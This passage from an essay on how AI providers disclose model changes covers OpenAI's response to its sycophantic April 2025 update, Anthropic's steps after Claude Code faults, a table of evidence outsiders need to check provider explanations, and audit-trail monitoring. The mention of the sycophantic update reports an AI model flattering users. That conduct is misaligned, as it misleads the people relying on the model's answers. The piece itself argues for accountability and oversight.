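After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the change because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce future ChatGPT updates, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. The `chat-latest` entries in the API changelog do not explain known limitations.

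Anthropic promises to keep the weights fixed for each model ID, but it doesn't promise to announce changes to the serving system. After the Claude Code faults, it promised to test every change to the tool's system prompt on each model and to gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions. These steps should prevent some faults, but Anthropic did not promise to publish the test results. A gradual rollout also makes it harder for outsiders to date the change behind a complaint, because users get the change on different days.

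What outsiders need depends on the provider's explanation:

| Provider's explanation | What outsiders would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Users' standards rose | Blind ratings of the product and of an unchanged reference from the same period |
| Serving fault | Start and end times, affected models and platforms, share of requests, a way to reproduce the fault |
| Changed prompt or setting | Old and new prompt text, defaults and harness versions, with test scores and the number of tasks |
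| Fault from training | Both snapshots, the changes in rewards or data, reward scores for paired answers, and results across checkpoints |

For the first row, Chen and colleagues consider saved prompt-answer pairs a stricter reference than an unchanged model, because people may send the model new kinds of prompts.

OpenAI's notice about the image bug meets part of this standard. It names the affected models and the type of input, and recommends that developers rerun their evaluations. But it doesn't give the start date or the size of the effect, so a developer with bad results from 23 September can't tell how much of the problem the bug caused.

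Independent monitoring can check some of a provider's dates. Leshin and colleagues designed their system to keep an audit trail of when an endpoint was stable and when it changed. If a provider claims that a fault lasted from Monday to Wednesday and the trail shows a change the previous Friday, the provider should explain the discrepancy. The trail can't confirm a claim about rewards or training data, and providers may have good reasons to keep those private. They could let an outside auditor inspect the reward scores and checkpoints and publish only the findings.
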